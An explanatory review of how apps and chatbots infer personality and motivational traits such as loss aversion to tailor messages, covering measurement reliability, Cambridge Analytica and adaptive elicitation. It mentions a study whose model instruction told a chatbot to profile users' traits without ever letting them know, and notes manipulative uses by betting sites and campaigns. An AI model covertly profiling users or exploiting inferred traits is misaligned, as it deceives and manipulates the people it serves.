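# Inferring Users' Personality and Motivation to Tailor AI Responses

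## What trait-based tailoring is and how its parts fit together

Trait-based tailoring means estimating a person's lasting psychological characteristics and adapting what a computer system shows them accordingly. The characteristics may be broad, such as how outgoing or anxious someone tends to be, or narrow, such as how strongly someone dislikes losing what they already have. Researchers in advertising, health and education have explored the idea. Chatbots have made it easier to try because they run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read and write ordinary language.

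### How the loop works for one user

An exercise app sends Marta, an invented user, notifications that read "Earn your badge" for three weeks, and she swipes them away. Then it sends "Don't lose your streak", and she goes for a walk. The same thing happens the following week. A human coach would notice the pattern, and software can detect it too, through a loop with four parts: signals, a trait estimate, a choice of message and feedback.

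*Signals* are the raw record of which notification the app sent and when, whether Marta opened it, and whether her phone counted steps in the next hour. They might also include her answers to a questionnaire or her chats with a built-in coach. From the signals, the software computes a *trait estimate*, in this case a number for how much more she responds to a threatened loss than to an offered gain, ideally with a margin of error. It stores the number in her *profile*, along with her age, step goal and other data. The app then uses the estimate to make its *choice of message*. If the estimate is high, it chooses the loss frame (what she forfeits by staying home) over the gain frame (what she earns by going out). Her response is the *feedback*, which the software records as a new signal and uses to adjust the estimate slightly.

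The loop can go wrong without anyone noticing. Perhaps the badge messages arrived at nine in the morning, when Marta was at work. Perhaps the streak messages seemed to work because only people who are already exercising have a streak to lose. If the app sends only streak messages from then on, it stops collecting evidence about badges, so a wrong estimate can stay wrong for months.

Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) built something close to this in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*. They asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week and describe each in 20 details, including mood, location, weather and recent exercise. An LLM used each description, sometimes with the person's personality scores, to decide whether the moment suited a message about physical activity and, if so, to write one. Participants rated the resulting 2,345 messages. Adding personality scores made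 no detectable difference to the ratings of individual messages. People who saw a larger share of personality-informed messages found the messages more personal and appropriate overall, but that share depended on which messages the model decided to send, so those people may have differed in other ways. The loop was also incomplete. The model had no record of earlier messages, and participants were rating hypothetical messages, so the ratings don't measure whether anyone would have exercised more.

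The loop doesn't determine what the message is for. Health coaching is an obvious use, since people tend to stop using apps whose messages have become predictable. In teaching, Borchers, Deininger and Pardos (2026) propose in *Toward Trait-Aware Learning Analytics* that traits be used to decide the pace, timing and wording of support for students. They point to conscientiousness, which predicts academic performance beyond cognitive ability, though they found no study in their field that had adapted support to validated trait measures and tested the result. A shop could use the estimate about Marta to tell her that her discount expires at midnight. A betting site could warn her that she is about to lose her free bet, and a political campaign could emphasize what the other party will take away from her.

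### Traits, states and the questionnaire as yardstick

A trait is a lasting difference between people in how they tend to feel, think or act, while a state is a passing condition. Marta may be cautious by temperament (a trait) and exhausted this Thursday (a state). The standard description of personality, the Big Five, has five broad traits: openness (curiosity, a taste for the new), conscientiousness (organisation, dependability, diligence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and to feel bad easily). Some researchers reverse the last one and call it emotional stability. Marta's sensitivity to losses is a narrower, motivational trait outside the Big Five.

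Psychologists mostly measure traits by asking people about themselves. The BFI-2, a common Big Five questionnaire, has 60 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the ratings add up to a score for each trait. Versions with only ten statements save time but are less precise. A claim that software can "infer personality" nearly always means that its estimates agree with scores like these. For instance, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 people exchange messages with a chatbot, then gave them the BFI-2 and compared the chatbot's scores with the questionnaire's (*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*). Questionnaire scores are an imperfect standard because people misjudge themselves and answer somewhat differently on different days.

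Researchers usually express the agreement as a correlation, written r. It runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), and it is negative when one measure rises as the other falls. Many of the figures for personality inference lie between 0.1 and 0.5. If a trait estimate correlates at 0.4 with the questionnaire score, and both follow a bell curve, an app that uses the estimate to sort users into above average and below average will put about 63 in every 100 on the correct side, compared with 50 for a coin toss. (The formula is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.) The other 37 get the message meant for the other group. That accuracy may be useful across a million users, but it gives little reason to be confident about the estimate for one person, such as Marta.

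The word "prompt" often causes confusion in this field because it has two meanings. Designers of health apps use it for the notification on Marta's phone, while people who work with LLMs use it for the text that steers the model, which the user usually never sees. In one version of the experiment by Peters and colleagues, that text was "You are a helpful assistant." In another, it told the chatbot to rate the user's Big Five traits and not to let the user know under any circumstances. It is clearer to call what Marta reads a *message* and the text that steers the model a *model instruction*.

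### Memory, demographics and mood

Much of what people call personalisation involves no trait estimate. A chatbot may simply reuse a preference the user has stated. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a user who likes meeting notes with headlines and bullet points; ChatGPT saves the preference and formats later notes that way. The distinction has been less clear since April 2025, when OpenAI added what it calls "insights" from past chats to the memories that users ask ChatGPT to save. ChatGPT infers these insights, which could in principle concern a user's temperament as easily as everyday details.

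Tailoring to demographics relies on facts such as age, sex or education. Two women of 34 in the same town can react differently to the same loss, but a system that has only their age and address will treat them alike. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that most studies of persuasion by chatbot instructed the model to tailor to opinions or demographics. Their results conflict. In one set of political experiments, tailoring to participants' stated preferences was the most effective strategy, though only in an analysis the researchers ran afterwards. A study with 77,000 participants found personalisation ineffective. Teeny and Matz, whose argument *Personalized to Persuade* relays, think the problem may be the choice of characteristics. They argue that if people attach little weight to their own demographics, messages based on them will have little effect, and personality or moral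 values should work better. Experiments on demographics cannot show whether they are right.

Reacting to mood means responding to a state. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) imagine a student, John, who emails his professor twice. In one email he has been stuck for hours and is starting to panic. In the other he has two ideas and is excited about both. A good professor would answer them in different tones, although John's personality has not changed.

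To estimate how much people's writing reflects their momentary state, Harry and colleagues took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, every post from a different forum, and had an LLM score them on 26 psychological scales. About 26% of the variation was between people, and the other 74% was between posts by the same person. The 74% is best read as an upper limit on the influence of momentary states, because it includes measurement error as well as real changes. That error may be large, since when the team scored the same posts by two methods, the two scores on a given scale correlated at just 0.06 on average. Harry and colleagues reply that the overall shape of each profile agreed much better (0.71), and that people's scores shifted between forums in interpretable ways. Even on a cautious reading, a single week of ignored notifications is weak evidence of a lasting trait.

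*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a chatbot that tracks the user's current condition from turn to turn and stores concrete facts about the user separately. A trait estimate would differ from both, since it should change slowly and still apply next month.

### From Facebook Likes to chatbots

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) made the idea famous with *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, which used Facebook Likes, the clicks by which people endorse a page, a band or a brand. They built a table with a row for each of 58,466 American volunteers and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, then compressed the columns into 100 components, each a pattern of Likes that tend to occur together. They fitted equations that predicted questionnaire scores from the components and tested them on people left out of the fitting. Predicted and actual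 scores correlated at r = 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or lower for the other three traits. Some of the links were baffling, such as liking "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

Kosinski and colleagues noted that 0.43 for openness is close to 0.50, the correlation between two sittings of the questionnaire itself, so a person's Likes were roughly as informative as the test. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the questionnaire had only 20 items and 0.50 is low for a personality test. Later work found broadly similar accuracy. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which pooled many studies using various kinds of social media data and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

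The 2013 paper also suggested that insurance advertisements might emphasise security when shown to neurotic users and threats when shown to emotionally stable ones. It warned that companies and governments could make such predictions about large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge.

A year later Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, was doing roughly that. He set up a company to model personality for SCL Elections, the firm behind the Cambridge Analytica brand. His app collected data from the Facebook users who installed it and from any of their friends whose privacy settings allowed it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated for three years. According to its final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020), some 300,000 people used the app, which by Facebook's estimate gathered data on up to 87 million people.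 Kogan's company passed data on about 30 million registered US voters to SCL, which merged it with voter files and commercial records and used it to sort people into clusters for political advertising.

It is much less clear what the firm achieved with all this. SCL claimed in its marketing material to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. It mostly used standard methods from free software libraries. The models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but their accuracy on anyone new was "likely much lower", and SCL's own staff expressed doubts in internal messages. The investigators could not establish whether Kogan's data was used in any particular part of a campaign, but they found signs that SCL had used similar models with data from the Republican National Committee.

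Kogan (2018), in *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan*, told a US Senate subcommittee that his own project had "little to no use" for targeting Facebook advertisements, because Facebook's tools did the job better. He had an obvious interest in saying so. But Eitan Hersh, a political scientist at Tufts University with no such interest, told another Senate committee that effective targeting of this kind "strikes me as implausible" (Tufts Now). He argued that campaigns find it very hard to persuade anyone, and that nobody had produced public evidence of the firm's success.

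Kogan also told British MPs that his scores were more accurate than random guesses but less accurate than assuming that everyone is average. This can be consistent with correlations of around 0.4. If the predicted scores have the same mean and spread as the real ones, their average squared error is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the trait, or 1.2 times the variance at r = 0.4. Assigning everyone the average gives an error equal to the variance. Predictions with a correlation below 0.5 therefore have a larger error than the average does, unless the modeller adjusts them towards the mean. The same scores can still rank people better than chance, which may be enough for an advertiser. It is not known whether any advertisement based on them changed a vote.

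LLMs have since removed two practical obstacles. To predict a trait from Likes, researchers needed thousands of people who had supplied both their Likes and their questionnaire scores, and a copywriter then had to write each version of the advertisement. An LLM can estimate a trait from text without a purpose-built training set and write a new message for every user on every occasion. It can also ask the user questions. Peters and colleagues obtained an average correlation of 0.44 when they instructed their chatbot to draw out the user's personality, compared with 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. Desmarais reported in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that researchers at ETH Zurich have since tried to infer personality from chat histories that ChatGPT users donated.

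Chatbots also now keep information about users for longer. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small share of users in February 2024 and opened it to all free users that September. In April 2025 it let the chatbot draw on all of a paying user's past conversations. By March 2026 stored memories were common enough for Google to launch a tool that moves them from other assistants into its own, Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes the demonstration, in which the user pastes in a block of text assembled from months of chats and adds it with one click. These memories are not trait estimates. OpenAI's examples of what ChatGPT remembers include a teacher's preferred lesson length and a toddler's love of jellyfish, but no personality scores.

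## Reward sensitivity, loss aversion and how stable they are

The app's estimate of Marta's sensitivity to losses could mean that she worries about bad outcomes in general, finds badges dull, gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, or approaches most tasks by trying to avoid mistakes. Psychologists and economists have separate theories and measures for these possibilities. In every case, the estimate is useful to the app only if it describes something lasting about her.

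### Approach and avoidance

The psychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed that two brain systems govern much of what people do. The behavioural activation system (BAS) responds to signs of reward, or of escape from punishment, by moving a person towards them and producing feelings such as hope and excitement. The behavioural inhibition system (BIS) responds to punishment, novelty and the absence of an expected reward by making a person hold back and feel anxious or frustrated. In this theory, reward sensitivity is how readily someone's BAS reacts.

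Gray expected the two systems to be independent because he thought they had separate physiological bases, but *The Behavioral Inhibition System/Behavioral Activation System Scales* cites community samples in which the two scores were related. An app would still lose information by placing users on a single line from "likes rewards" to "fears punishment", because someone who reacts strongly to both and someone who reacts to neither would land at the same point in the middle.

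Much of the research relies on a questionnaire that Charles Carver and Teri White published in 1994. The University of Miami's *BIS/BAS scales* reproduces its 24 statements, four of which are fillers. People rate each statement from "very true for me" to "very false for me". Seven statements measure the BIS, for example "I worry about making mistakes" and "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit". Thirteen measure the BAS, in three groups: Drive ("I go out of my way to get things I want"), Fun Seeking ("I crave excitement and new sensations") and Reward Responsiveness ("It would excite me to win a contest").

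The three BAS groups emerged from the answers; Carver and White had not planned them. Carver advises against adding them together, because Fun Seeking partly reflects impulsiveness, which the others do not. An app that stores one number for "reward sensitivity" therefore loses a distinction that Carver wants to keep.

The scores also overlap with the Big Five. *Bridging Classical and Revised Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory Research* predicts more anxiety and neuroticism in people with high BIS scores, and more extraversion and impulsivity in people with high BAS scores. If an app already has good estimates of extraversion and neuroticism, a BIS/BAS questionnaire will probably add less new information than one would expect from the different scale names.

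It is less clear that the questionnaire measures how people respond to actual rewards. *Personality neuroscience and psychopathology* points out that Carver and White checked their scales against other self-reports, such as how happy people said they were about an expected reward and how nervous about an expected punishment. This shows that people describe themselves consistently, but not that high scorers work harder for a badge. The paper also cites later analyses in which the BIS scale appears to mix anxiety with a more immediate fear, which Gray's revised theory assigns to a different system.

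The scores also differ in stability. *Multidimensional assessments of impulsivity in women with bulimia nervosa, bipolar disorders* reports that in the Chinese version, the correlation between two sittings is 0.72 for the BIS and 0.44 to 0.67 for the BAS scales. The lowest figure is for Reward Responsiveness, which is arguably the closest to what Marta's app is meant to infer.

### Losses against gains

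Reward sensitivity is about how strongly someone reacts to a reward. Loss aversion is a comparison between two reactions. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it a central part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. In this theory people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have now, and losses typically count for more. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, use this standard form of the value function:

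- for gains (x ≥ 0): v(x) = x^ρ
- for losses (x < 0): v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ

Here x is the amount of money won or lost. The exponent ρ (rho) sets the curvature, and when it is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The coefficient λ (lambda) applies only to losses. A person is loss averse if λ is above 1, treats losses and gains alike if λ is exactly 1, and is what Chapman and colleagues call loss tolerant if λ is below 1.

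Suppose someone offers Marta a coin toss in which she wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. She would gain $2.50 on average by playing. It is reasonable to set ρ to 1 for small sums, so if her λ is 2, the toss is worth ½ × 15 − ½ × 2 × 10 = −2.5 to her, and she declines. If her λ is 1.2, the toss is worth +1.5, and she plays. She accepts when her λ is below the ratio of the gain to the loss, here 1.5, and declines when it is above. A researcher can find a person's λ by offering tosses with different ratios and noting where the person switches from yes to no.

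Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, gathered 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient λ from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This fits the textbook rule that losses weigh about twice as much as gains. But the narrow interval describes uncertainty about the average, while tailoring depends on how much people differ. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) note that a population can be loss averse on average while some of its members weigh losses and gains equally, or even weigh gains more.

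Chapman and colleagues found far more people who weigh losses less than gains than experts expected. (Colin Camerer, an economist at Caltech, is an author of both papers.) They ran three surveys of representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all, with real payments. One question offered a coin toss that paid $10 or cost $12, a losing bet on average. If ρ is 1, only someone with a λ below about 0.83 should take it. In the sample of 1,000 who saw this question, 60% took the bet, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. The 87 experts whom the team asked to forecast the results were nearly right about the students (31%) but guessed 30% for the general public.

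The researchers estimated each person's λ with an adaptive questionnaire, which picks each new gamble based on the previous answers. Depending on the survey, 47% to 57% of the general public were classified as loss tolerant, compared with 16% to 32% of students. The procedure started from an assumed typical λ of 2.3, so any bias would be towards finding loss aversion.

A general liking for gambling doesn't seem to explain this result, because most people in the same sample were cautious when they had nothing to lose. Only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90. Chapman and colleagues tested a version of another explanation, that people were careless because they were betting points the researchers had given them. In that version, people disregard losses beyond their stake in the study, and it fitted the choices very poorly.

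A more convincing explanation for the gap is that earlier researchers mostly studied students and often gave people no chance to show loss tolerance. In one earlier study of the general population, none of the 56 lotteries lost money on average, so someone with a λ of 0.7 would have accepted nearly all of them and looked much like someone with a λ of 0.95.

This is a reason to measure individuals before tailoring responses to them. A designer who has read that losses loom larger than gains may send everyone the streak message, when about half the users may not be loss averse. The measure is also somewhat related to life outside the survey. Loss-tolerant people reported more recent gambling, more of their assets in shares and more financial shocks, and Chapman and colleagues worry that such people are easier to exploit. We cannot tell from coin-toss choices whether loss-averse people respond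 better to loss frames.

### Regulatory focus and fit

In 1997, E. Tory Higgins, a psychologist at Columbia University, set out regulatory focus theory, which starts from the observation that people can pursue the same goal in different ways. Of two students who want a top mark, one might read beyond the syllabus while the other checks three times that she has met every requirement. Higgins called the first tendency *promotion*, a concern with hopes, progress and gains, and the second *prevention*, a concern with duties, safety and avoiding mistakes.

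Regulatory focus differs from Gray's theory because both students are approaching something they want, whereas a strongly reacting BIS would make the prevention-focused student hold back. It also differs from loss aversion, whose coefficient λ compares the weight of a loss with that of an equal gain. Regulatory focus concerns which outcomes a person watches for and which strategy feels natural. Higgins also treated focus as partly a state, which experimenters can shift for a few minutes by asking people to write about their hopes or their obligations.

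In 2000 Higgins added the idea of *regulatory fit*. He argued that when people pursue a goal in a way that suits their focus, the activity "feels right" and they become more engaged in it. For messages, the theory predicts that gain frames suit promotion-focused people and loss frames suit prevention-focused people. Much of the research on matched messages starts from this prediction.

The theories imply different messages and rewards for Marta's app. If she has a highly reactive BIS, a mild reproach might motivate her as much as the threat to her streak, though she might also hate it and delete the app. If she is prevention focused, a reminder of what she promised her doctor could work even though she loses nothing by ignoring it. If she is loss averse, she should refuse to swap her streak for a badge of equal worth. But since λ is a ratio, it can be high either because losses matter a great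 deal to her or because the gains on offer matter very little. In the second case, the app needs better badges.

### Does loss aversion follow the person or the setting?

Calling any of this a trait assumes that it stays with Marta from one situation to the next. The psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart challenged that assumption in 2015 by changing only the range of gambles people saw. They proposed that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have recently seen, so a gain of £32 looks small when gains range from £24 to £80 but large when they range from £12 to £40. In their experiments, loss aversion shrank, disappeared and occasionally reversed as the ranges changed.

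In *Losing my loss aversion*, Rakow, Cheung and Restelli (2020) repeated the test and brought the same people back for a second session with different gambles. Each session had 64 coin tosses to accept or reject. In the first session, the median λ was 1.36 when gains ran up to 80 and losses up to 40, and 0.85 with the ranges swapped. Among the 88 people with usable data, λ estimates from the two sessions had a correlation of 0.30 and a rank correlation of 0.16, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had changed everyone's conditions between sessions, so 0.30 probably understates how consistent people are. The correlation was 0.36 after they allowed for those changes.

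In *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected to the 2015 experiments because people in different conditions had judged different lotteries. Comparing their λ values was therefore like comparing marks from two different exams. When André and de Langhe kept only the lotteries that all the conditions shared, the pattern disappeared. The title of the reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range*, repeats the original claim that people's choices depend on which gains and losses they have seen, but it also states that estimates of λ "are not a reliable measure of loss aversion".

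In the experiment by Rakow and colleagues, three gambles, each with an equal gain and loss, appeared in every condition. In the first session, people accepted them 30% of the time when gains had the wider range and 66% of the time when losses did. We can compare these rates without estimating λ. Something about the setting changed people's choices on identical bets, although it may have made them more willing to accept gambles in general rather than made them weigh losses less.

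Spektor, Kellen and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute and relative stability of loss aversion across contexts*, tested how stable loss aversion is in three experiments. Participants chose between two lotteries instead of accepting or rejecting a single gamble, because accept-or-reject choices give unreliable estimates. Each person made choices in two settings, one with ranges of gains and losses meant to produce loss aversion and one with ranges meant to produce gain seeking. The second experiment left time between the two settings, and the third combined the best features of the first two.

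The effect of the setting was inconsistent. In one comparison, people who began in the gain-seeking setting chose the riskier lottery 68% of the time there and 66% of the time in the other setting. In another, with 185 people, the average was 62% in the gain-seeking setting and 55% in the loss-averse one. Differences between people were much larger, with a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points, roughly five times that seven-point shift. Spektor and colleagues conclude that a setting can change everyone's level of loss aversion while leaving their ranking relative to each other much the same.

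Some of the apparent stability could be inertia, a habit that people form in the first few minutes and then keep. In the comparison with 185 people, the setting people started in made more difference than the one they were currently in. A time gap between the settings broke the habit only for people who had started in one of the two.

### Stability over months and years

Longer gaps between tests make inertia a less likely explanation. Chapman and colleagues repeated a ten-question version of their survey after six months. *Decision-Making in Suicidal Behavior* reports a study that gave people a list of coin tosses three times over four months, starting with 2,203 usable scores. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), an audit of financial advice from LLMs, examines a simpler measure that banks and apps might well use, a single question about how much financial risk a person is willing to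 take. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same 3,712 people this question in 2007 and 2009.

| Measure | Gap | Correlation | Same side of the average both times, per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 coin tosses, with new ranges the second time (Rakow and colleagues) | mostly 1 to 3 nights | 0.30 | 60 |
| Ten adaptive gambles (Chapman and colleagues) | 6 months | 0.38 | 62 |
| One question on financial risk (*Same Person, Different Advice*) | 2 years | 0.47 | 66 |
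| List of coin tosses (*Decision-Making in Suicidal Behavior*) | up to 4 months | 0.52 to 0.63 | 67 to 72 |

The last column assumes bell curves, so it is only approximate. Chapman and colleagues counted directly, classifying people as loss tolerant if their λ was below 1 and loss averse if it was above 1. Of the people classified as loss tolerant the first time, 71% were loss tolerant again the second time. Of those classified as loss averse, 67% were loss averse again. About half would have matched by chance.

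These correlations reflect both real change and measurement error. The financial crisis came between the two consumer surveys and must have changed some people's minds, yet the average answer hardly moved while 41% of people changed their answer. Better instruments improve reliability. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reports good to excellent reliability when the gambles were adjusted to the point where each person was undecided, compared with correlations of 0.25 to 0.61 for loss aversion in earlier work. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that there is no trait, but it does mean that an app with a handful of observations should not rely on its estimate for long.

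### When two measures disagree

Different measures of the same trait should also agree with one another. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this for risk preference, a broader concept to which loss aversion contributes, in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They pooled data on 358 measures from more than 579,000 people. Some measures asked people how willing they were to take risks, some asked how often they smoked, drank or gambled, and others had them choose between lotteries or play a game with money at stake.

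The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. It was around 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds, such as a questionnaire and a lottery. At a correlation of 0.1, a questionnaire and a lottery task would put a person on the same side of average about 53 times in 100.

Choice tasks were also the least reliable. On a scale where 1 means no random error, they averaged 0.25, against 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks. They were also less reliable than questionnaires about people's moods. These results count against the assumption that behaviour must be a truer guide to a person than what they say about themselves. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that lottery tasks are so artificial and structured that people's choices in them can reveal little about their personality.

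Measurement noise explains little of this disagreement. The reliability of the measures accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed. Whether they concerned the same part of life, such as investing or health, mattered much more. Pedroni (2017) also found inconsistency across several ways of measuring risk preference. People's level of risk preference, their rank relative to others and their prospect theory parameters all changed from one measure to the next, partly because people used different strategies in different tasks. On this view, people may partly construct a preference when asked for it.

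Questionnaires on loss aversion have a related weakness. De Baets and Buelens (2012), in *Development of the Loss Aversion Questionnaire*, wrote one without gambles because they thought that short mathematical choices leave personality little time to appear. Its statements concern losses such as losing all one's belongings in a fire or losing a boss's good opinion. In an early version, scores correlated at about 0.30 with anxiety. But the main study compared the questionnaire only with other questionnaires and not with people's choices, so it doesn't show whether people with high scores would refuse the $10 coin toss.

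### The case for a trait

Defenders of loss aversion accept that it varies but argue that it is still real. In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) tested what strengthens or weakens it in five samples totalling 17,720 people. People with more knowledge and experience of a subject were less loss averse about it, which fits the idea that people construct preferences on the spot and have more to draw on when they know the subject. In their subtitle, the researchers concede that loss aversion "has moderators" but call reports of its death greatly exaggerated. Blood pressure also varies, rising when people climb stairs, but doctors still find it useful to know who has high blood pressure.

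The best evidence that a person's loss aversion carries over between tasks comes from *Individual-level loss aversion in riskless and risky choices* (Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann, 2021), which studied customers of a German car manufacturer. Interviewers asked 360 of them for the lowest price at which they would sell a toy car if they owned it, and the highest price they would pay for it if they didn't. The ratio of the two prices can serve as a measure of loss aversion that involves no gambling. For example, someone who would sell for €6 but pay only €3 has a ratio of 2. The same people then accepted or rejected six coin tosses, each with a possible win of €6 and a possible loss that ranged from €2 to €7 across the tosses.

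The two measures correlated at 0.677, far above any correlation in the review by Bagaïni and colleagues. This is strong support for a common disposition, but both tasks took place in one interview of about an hour, so the result doesn't show whether the disposition is stable over time. Only the last of the six coin tosses was a losing bet on average, which made it hard to distinguish loss-tolerant people from neutral ones. Chapman and colleagues, in their much larger samples, found no correlation between this buying-and-selling gap and loss aversion in gambles. The different objects and procedures may explain the conflict, but if a change of procedure can eliminate the correlation, an app can't assume that its own procedure measures a common disposition.

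The evidence best fits the view that loss aversion is partly a stable trait. People differ in how heavily they weigh losses, and some of that difference lasts for months. But how heavily a person weighs losses also depends on the stakes, their experience and the other options they see.

### Carrying an estimate from one setting to another

An app that sends streak messages to the more loss-averse half of its users needs only their rank order, which seems to hold fairly well when the setting changes. A fixed rule, such as a loss frame for everyone whose λ is above 1, depends on the level of λ, so a change of setting can move thousands of users across the cutoff even though they haven't changed.

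An exercise app itself sets the rewards and penalties its users see. Suppose it starts offering large prizes but keeps the penalties small. If Marta behaves like the people in Rakow's experiment, small rewards will now look poor to her beside the large ones, and the software will record her as more loss averse than it did in the spring. If an adaptive app sends Marta mainly threats and her neighbour mainly rewards, it also can't safely compare their estimates, for the reason André and de Langhe gave about lotteries.

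Using the estimate in another product is riskier still. Measures from different parts of life agree so little that Marta's response to a streak is weak evidence of how she would feel about a fall in her pension fund. A careful designer would store the setting and date with the estimate, widen its margin of error as it ages, and measure again before using it for anything new.

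## Estimating motivational traits from choices and behaviour

Marta's app has to infer her loss aversion (λ) from what she does. A single action is weak evidence, because two people with the same λ may choose differently, and one person may choose differently from day to day. The app needs a formula for how likely each choice would be at each possible value of λ. It can then find the values that make her actual choices most likely.

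### What one refused gamble reveals

For a 50-50 gamble to gain G or lose L, a common formula is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(0.5G − 0.5λL)))

The expression 0.5G − 0.5λL is the gamble's worth to the person, calculated as in Marta's coin toss in the previous section. When the worth is zero, they accept half the time. The number m describes how consistently they follow this valuation. When m is close to zero, their choices are nearly random, and when it is large, they almost always accept gambles with a positive worth and decline those with a negative worth.

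Suppose the app allows only three values of λ (1, 2 and 3), assigns them equal probability, and sets m to 0.5. It offers a user a 50-50 gamble to gain 15 or lose 10, and the user declines.

| λ | Worth of the gamble | Chance of declining | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 3 | −7.5 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The app calculates the last column using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each starting belief by the chance of declining, then divides by the total so that the beliefs add up to 1. Since the starting beliefs were equal, the figure for λ = 1 is 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.78 + 0.98), or 0.11.

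The refusal makes a λ of 1 unlikely, but it does little to separate 2 from 3, since people with either value would usually refuse. The result also depends on m. If the user taps through the questions carelessly and m is really 0.1, the probabilities for λ values of 1, 2 and 3 should be 0.26, 0.33 and 0.40, close to where they started. Overestimating how consistent users are therefore makes the estimate of λ look more certain than it should after only a few choices. For this reason, researchers usually estimate m and λ together, which takes many more choices.

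### Picking the next question

The app would now learn more by offering a gamble to gain 25 or lose 10 than by repeating the same gamble. Someone with a λ of 2 would accept the new gamble 78% of the time, and someone with a λ of 3 only 22% of the time. If the user accepts, the probability that λ is 2 rises to 0.58. If the user declines, the probability that λ is 3 rises to 0.81. On average, the app would gain 0.30 bits of information from the new gamble, 0.23 from the old one, and only 0.12 from a losing bet to gain 10 or lose 12.

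*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that automates this reasoning. DOSE starts with a model of how people choose and a set of beliefs about the model's parameters, then repeatedly asks the most informative question and updates the beliefs based on the answer. In the paper's simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods.

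Chapman and colleagues used this adaptive questionnaire in the surveys that found about half of Americans are loss tolerant. They initially treated every λ from 0.1 to 4.5 as equally likely, along with a range of values for the curvature of the value function. They needed the curvature because a person may refuse the gamble above out of a general dislike of risk, which questions with only gains help to measure separately. The full version had 20 questions. A shorter version had 10, and its estimates stayed closer to the starting assumptions.

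Adaptive questions might give people a reason to answer falsely, since refusing a gamble now could bring better ones later. Chapman and colleagues cite a study in which even very sophisticated participants did not seem to do this after the researcher told them they could. But those participants had little to gain, and a shopper who learned that refusing offers led to bigger discounts would have a much stronger motive.

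The method also depends on its model of choice being correct. If someone refuses every gamble on religious grounds, DOSE will keep raising its estimate of λ, even though the refusals have nothing to do with how that person feels about losses.

### A bank that asks its clients openly

Financial institutions in Europe and the United States have to check that their investment advice suits the client, including the client's willingness to take risks. The European Securities and Markets Authority has asked firms to take findings from behavioural finance into account, and it names loss aversion as one of them. Van Dolder and Vandenbroucke (2024), in *Behavioral risk profiling*, report how the Irish subsidiary of a large Belgian bank did so with 3,401 clients between July 2020 and March 2021. (Vandenbroucke is affiliated with a Belgian company, everyoneINVESTED, as well as two universities.)

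The bank's method has three steps and makes no assumptions about curvature or how people distort probabilities. For example, suppose a client has €10,000 to invest and the bank sets a possible gain of €2,000, or 20% of the total. The client's answers in this example are invented.

1. Find the sure gain that the client likes exactly as much as a 50% chance of €2,000. Say it is €800.
2. Find the loss that would make a 50-50 gamble between that loss and the €2,000 gain exactly as good as nothing. Say it is €1,000.
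3. Find the sure loss that the client dislikes exactly as much as a 50% chance of losing that €1,000. Say it is €400.

Step 2 showed that the chance of the gain and the chance of the loss cancel out for this client. The client values the sure amounts from steps 1 and 3 the same as those two chances, so the sure amounts cancel out too. Gaining €800 is therefore as good for this client as losing €400 is bad, which makes the client's loss aversion 800/400, or 2.

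The software estimated these amounts by showing clients pairs of options and using each choice to narrow the range of possible values, so clients never had to name an amount themselves. This kind of adaptive questioning is simpler than DOSE and needs no starting beliefs about the client.

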